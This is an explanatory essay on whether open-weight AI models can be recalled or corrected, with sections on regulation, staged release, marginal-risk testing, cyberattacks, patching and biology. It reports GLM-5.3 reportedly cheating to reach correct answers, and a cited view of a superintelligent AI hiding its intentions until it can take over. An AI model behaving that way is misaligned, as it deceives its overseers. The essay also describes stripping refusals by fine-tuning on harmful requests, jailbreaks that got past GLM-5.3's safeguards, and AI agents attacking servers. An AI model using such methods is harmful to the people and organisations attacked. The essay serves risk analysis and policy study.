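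The Act exempts providers of open-weight models from some duties, mainly writing technical documentation. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce their systemic risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

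It is unclear what a recall would require of an open-weight provider. The Act defines recall for an AI system, such as a finished medical product, but not for a model. The Commission could certainly tell a provider to delete its own files, notify hosting sites and warn the users it knows about. It probably could not fine the provider for failing to delete copies on other people's computers, since measures have to be appropriate.

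Most people who fine-tune a model are outside the scope of Article 93. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a fine-tuner counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a clinic that fine-tuned all the model's weights would reach this threshold at about 5 trillion tokens, because each token takes roughly the same amount of computation in both kinds of training. A medical dataset of 10 million tokens is 500,000 times smaller than that.

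The threshold exempts small organisations from rules meant for large developers. It also exempts someone who strips out a model's refusals, because doing so takes hardly any computing power. If that person publishes the result, the Commission can't use Article 93 against them as a provider. Authorities would have to rely on other laws or on the hosting site's willingness to act. National authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a risky AI system it has built on a model. This power works much better against a clinic's supplier, which authorities can identify and locate, than against an anonymous publisher.

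Under these rules, providers of new general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, through Article 93 and fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In December 2026, therefore, the Commission had been able to request a recall for four months, and the providers of many of the open models that people had built on did not yet have to comply.

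The US order of June 2026 depended on Anthropic's control of its own machines. US export rules have long excluded published software and technology, so a similar order would be hard to apply to weights that anyone can download. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as their abilities approached those of closed ones.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The requirement covered only copies and derivatives under the developer's control, so a developer could have published its weights and still complied.

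China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also focus on services. A company that offers such a service to the Chinese public must stop any illegal output it finds, correct the model (for example, by further training), and report the matter to the authorities. The government can presumably tell a Chinese developer to stop publishing a model, but the rules provide no way to retrieve copies from people abroad.

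A law can reach private copies by making possession a crime. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for possessing an AI tool designed to make images of child sexual abuse. Such a law gives people a reason to delete even copies that nobody has traced. It is much easier to justify for a tool with no legitimate use than for a general model that can help doctors treat patients but can also help someone make poison.

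### The period before the weights are public

A developer can withdraw a model completely only while nobody else has the files. Z.ai still had that option during the two weeks it delayed the release of GLM-5.3. Axios reported that Z.ai let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments during the delay. If they had found something alarming, Z.ai could have retrained the model or cancelled the release.

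Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed GLM-5.3 after releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary restrictions on GLM-5.3 with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacking computer systems and have set no date for opening them. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* shows 442,064 downloads of the official files, which anyone could download without permission. Many of these will be repeat downloads by the same people or programs. Even if only one in a thousand led to a lasting copy, more than 400 such copies would exist.

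Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how hard a flaw is to find. Suppose testers have a 5 per cent chance each day of finding an obvious flaw. The chance that they find it within 14 days is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51 per cent, and within 90 days it is 99 per cent. If the daily chance is 1 per cent for a subtler flaw, the chance of finding it is 13 per cent within two weeks and 60 per cent within 90 days, and it takes about 230 days to reach 90 per cent. These rates are invented, and real testers find more at first and less later.

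Who gets access during the delay matters as much as its length. Partners can keep a model they download, as Meta discovered with LLaMA, but not one they use only on the developer's machines. Hugging Face lets publishers require users to request access before downloading files, and the demonstration page *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* shows a setup in which someone reviews each request by hand. Recalling the model then depends on everyone who was approved cooperating and keeping the files secure.

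Developers can also release a family of models one at a time, from smallest to largest. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions over nearly nine months. It could not take back a published version, but it could watch how people used each one before deciding about the next. Before OpenAI released the largest version, two graduate students trained and published their own copy of it.

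A developer could also let customers fine-tune the model on its own machines for a few months before publishing the weights, to see which kinds of training data weaken the safeguards.

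## How much harm an uncorrected copy can do

If a developer can't withdraw a model or get a fix to everyone who has it, some faulty copies will stay in use. A medical model that confuses milligrams with micrograms can hurt a clinic's patients regardless of what other models are available. Deliberate misuse is different, because someone who wants to break into a computer network can choose among many tools. An uncorrected copy adds to the danger only if it lets that person do more, or do it more easily, than the alternatives would.

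### The harm a model adds

The marginal risk of a released model is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with search engines, textbooks, hired help and other AI models. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of fraud, and 2 per cent, or 20 people, succeed with existing tools. If a new open model raises the success rate to 3 per cent, its marginal risk is ten more frauds a year. If a competitor's open model had already raised the rate to 2.9 per cent, the new model would add only one.

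Deleting every copy of a model prevents almost no deliberate harm once anyone can download a more capable model without safeguards.

But small increases in harm compound. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the number of successful frauds by 10 per cent. Each developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, but together the ten releases multiply the number of frauds by 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6. A developer that compares its model only with the previous release will miss this, so it also needs a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of the ten models came out.

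### Testing the worst derivative before release

A developer can estimate marginal risk by making the most dangerous derivative it can and comparing it with what is already available. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described testing gpt-oss this way, which OpenAI called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

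Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the "High" danger level in the company's Preparedness Framework. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it was not a substantial advance over them.

The comparison with other open models is the better guide to marginal risk, because few criminals could have used o3 with its safeguards switched off. o3 mainly served as a safety threshold, and that threshold has since moved. In November 2026 OpenAI rated its closed model GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for hacking, the level above High, according to EconoTimes (*GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Learning that an open model was slightly worse than OpenAI's best would no longer be reassuring.

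Testing a model before release can also miss abilities that later training brings out. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement in *GLM-5.3* to training after that stage. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai admits that this ability grew faster than it expected. It announced the two models only two months apart. Few holders have Z.ai's computing power, but anyone who tested GLM-5.2 in June and assumed that further training could not make it more dangerous would have been wrong by August.

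*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much safeguards reduce the danger a model poses. A model's effective dangerous capability is its accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects multiplied by the share of harmful requests it complies with. The safety gap is how much this figure rises when the safeguards are removed.

The invented figures below show how the gap can grow with a model's size even when both models refuse equally often.

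| Model | Accuracy | Compliance before and after removal | Effective capability before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35% | 10%, 90% | 0.035, 0.315 | 0.28 |
| Large | 70% | 10%, 90% | 0.07, 0.63 | 0.56 |

A larger model knows more, so removing its refusals exposes more harmful knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards made a bigger difference as model size increased in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which they tested from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. One way they removed the safeguards was by fine-tuning the models on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

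The measure is rough. Accuracy comes from multiple-choice questions, so a model that answers at random but complies with every request still scores about 0.25 on four-choice questions. Compliance comes from a different set of questions, and a model may comply most often on the topics where it is least accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues would prefer realistic requests with answers written by experts, but they know of no such test and think publishing one could be dangerous.

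A large safety gap doesn't necessarily mean a large marginal risk. If a dozen equally capable models are already available without safeguards, one more adds little risk, however much its refusals had blocked. Both studies also used models that are far less capable than newer ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released eight months after o3.

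### How far open models trail at hacking

A hosted model's restrictions can keep an ability out of general circulation only until open models catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. To make the estimate, it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require an expert. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

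GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks, but on the networks it only matched one that was nearly seven months old. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it rests on fewer tests. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could attack a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

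Open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one Claude run. A cheaper model can therefore add to the harm even if it is no more capable than existing ones, because more people can afford to try and each can try more often.

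AISI finished those tests before GLM-5.3 came out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the new model with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and Mythos Preview produced 56. The difference in success rates, 12 against 14 per cent, could easily be due to chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

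The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

| Tester and subject | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Months between them |
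|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Fasano and colleagues, browser exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Nearly 5 |

The security company Irregular found a longer lag between closed and open models. GLM-5.3 refused none of the company's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models had begun to produce such results about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

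In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had apparently seen much of the original code in training, and recalling it contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Pogorelec notes that closed models also recall code, so this may not distort the comparison with them much. The scores could still overstate a model's skill with private software it has never seen. But an attacker targeting open-source software, which many companies use, would benefit from the same recall.

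Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 across all kinds of ability. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, because open models fall further behind on private ones. If so, the true lag could be closer to eight months. Either way, a hosting policy delays the spread of an ability by months, and its value depends on what defenders do in that time.

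### Harm from open models since the summer of 2026

Tests measure what a model can do, but not whether people have used open models to cause serious harm. That question became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026.

In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that the worst warnings about Mythos had turned out to be wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little sign that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in danger. He was arguing against people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

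A wave of critical security flaws, which some people called Black October, then emerged in the PHP programming language, the code-hosting software GitLab and elsewhere. At the end of that month, Lambert said in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by what he had written but was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability but not a catastrophe.

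Lambert's original evidence was thin, since attackers may take more than a month to adopt a new tool and victims may take more than a month to notice an attack. But the October wave is also weak evidence against him, because it consisted largely of disclosures of flaws, and defenders find flaws too. Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos alone uncovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A rise in reported flaws could therefore come from defenders using closed models, attackers using open ones, or both.

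Attributing an incident to open weights requires evidence that the attacker used an open-weight model, that the model ran from downloaded files instead of its maker's service, and that no other tool would have done as well. Few public reports include evidence of all three.

The best-documented large case began at the end of August. *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF*, by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to break into print-management servers. The attacker compromised at least 440 servers, nearly half of them in education, at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, but GreyNoise doesn't say whether the attacker had downloaded it or was renting access. If the attacker was renting access, the host could have noticed and stopped the attack.

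The damage was also uneven. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3 per cent of those identified. GreyNoise says ordinary security measures made a difference, and an outside filter stopped at least one attack completely.

In another case, a Chinese-speaking attacker let a DeepSeek model choose and attack targets by itself, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which examined the attacker's files. The attacker reached the model through DeepSeek's own interface, so the attacks didn't depend on the model's weights being published. The autonomous attacks didn't fully compromise any target. The same person stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, but did so manually, with conventional tools.

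That attacker had also tried American models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The attacker relied instead on a more permissive host. The case supports the argument that hosts can obstruct attackers, but only if they want to.

Other incidents from the same months have no established connection with open models. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article in the newsletter of the venture capital firm a16z, Ezra and Zhang (2026) point out that two of the largest incidents required no new security flaw. Attackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance through one engineer's laptop, and attacks on supermarket refrigeration used weaknesses that had been public for months. Ezra and Zhang believe AI has made such attacks cheaper, and it may have, but correcting every copy of GLM-5.3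 might not have prevented either of these.

The evidence so far shows that attackers have done harm using models with published weights. It doesn't show how much of that harm depended on the weights being public, and none of the harm yet resembles the disaster that Wiblin feared.

### Repairing the software under attack

If nobody can correct the model, defenders can still repair the systems it could attack. People who run a vulnerable server usually want it repaired, whereas a criminal using a stripped model doesn't want the model corrected. The repair also prevents human hackers and every copy of the model, including private copies that nobody can trace, from exploiting that flaw. Uren, writing in Lawfare, therefore wants governments to do more to secure their own systems and those of companies.

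But a published repair can also help attackers. Developers of open-source programs often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), working for Epoch AI, had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped in its Firefox browser. The model produced a working exploit for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

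Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing and took the model between 12 and 48 hours. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic practice environment, so a beginner with $1,000 could not simply have repeated their work. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost about $100,000 and failed. The model also found another flaw in Firefox, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. In November, Google found an AI tool built to turn security patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*).

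Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install and getting them to users faster. Secrecy may not be enough, though. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, with only a rough idea of what the flaw was about.

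After an update ships, the outcome depends on how fast users install it. Ezra and Zhang cite a 2017 study in which professionals took a median of 22 days to build an exploit for a newly found flaw. If half of the remaining users update every seven days, 0.5<sup>22/7</sup>, or 11 per cent, of users would still be exposed after 22 days. If an attacker needs only two days, 82 per cent would still be exposed. To cut that to 11 per cent, half of the remaining users would have to update about every 15 hours.

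A browser can come close to that because one company controls it and can update it automatically. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Many other systems are much harder to repair. The refrigeration controllers no longer received updates, so their owners could only replace them or disconnect them from the internet. In 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

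Attackers began exploiting software flaws faster before open models could help them. Ezra and Zhang cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the average time from disclosure of a flaw to its first use in an attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. By 2024, the average first use came a day before disclosure. Professional criminals and state groups were already that fast before AI agents could do the work. Ezra and Zhang think the agents matter because they let less skilled people attack just as quickly and make small organisations worth attacking. They expect outbreaks like WannaCry rather than a general collapse.

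If software has an active maintainer and updates itself, fixing its flaws can therefore replace much of the need to correct a model that could attack it. Hosted models help because defenders can use them to find flaws before open models catch up. EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes to Mozilla. A lead of four to seven months is long enough to repair a browser many times, but far too short to replace the control equipment in every supermarket or hospital.

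### Biology

An uncorrected copy that gave substantial help with a biological weapon would be much harder to offset than one that helped with hacking because, as Amodei pointed out, a defence against a new disease could take years. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can help, but only against people who have to buy from a supplier that checks.

There is less evidence that open models give such help. In April 2026, Interconnects described the biological risk as more hypothetical than the risk to computer systems. The lag that AISI measured doesn't settle the question, because AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other abilities.

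The best direct evidence comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. Comparing the two groups tests marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI models add to the tools anyone already has.

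In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group. The difference, about four people against five, was not statistically significant. But the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, a difference slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times.

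So few people finished the whole series that the trial could not rule out a large effect of AI on completion. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13 per cent, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about seven times in ten. The participants were also beginners. A trained biologist might get more help from a model, because they could recognise good advice and carry it out, or less, because they would already know most of it.

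The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and by December 2026 open models had overtaken many of the closed models from mid-2025. A clinic or a government can't assume that the trial's result still applies, and repeating it takes months, while models keep improving. Hacking tests are much easier to keep current, since a program can run hundreds of attempts in a few days without a laboratory or volunteers.

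Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open models to hack people and cause billions of dollars in damage, but treats this as a loss society can absorb. It makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it is ready to take over, because waiting for proof of the danger would be foolish. An epidemic that a model helped cause falls between these two cases. People would notice it and could respond, but correcting the model would not help those who had already fallen ill.
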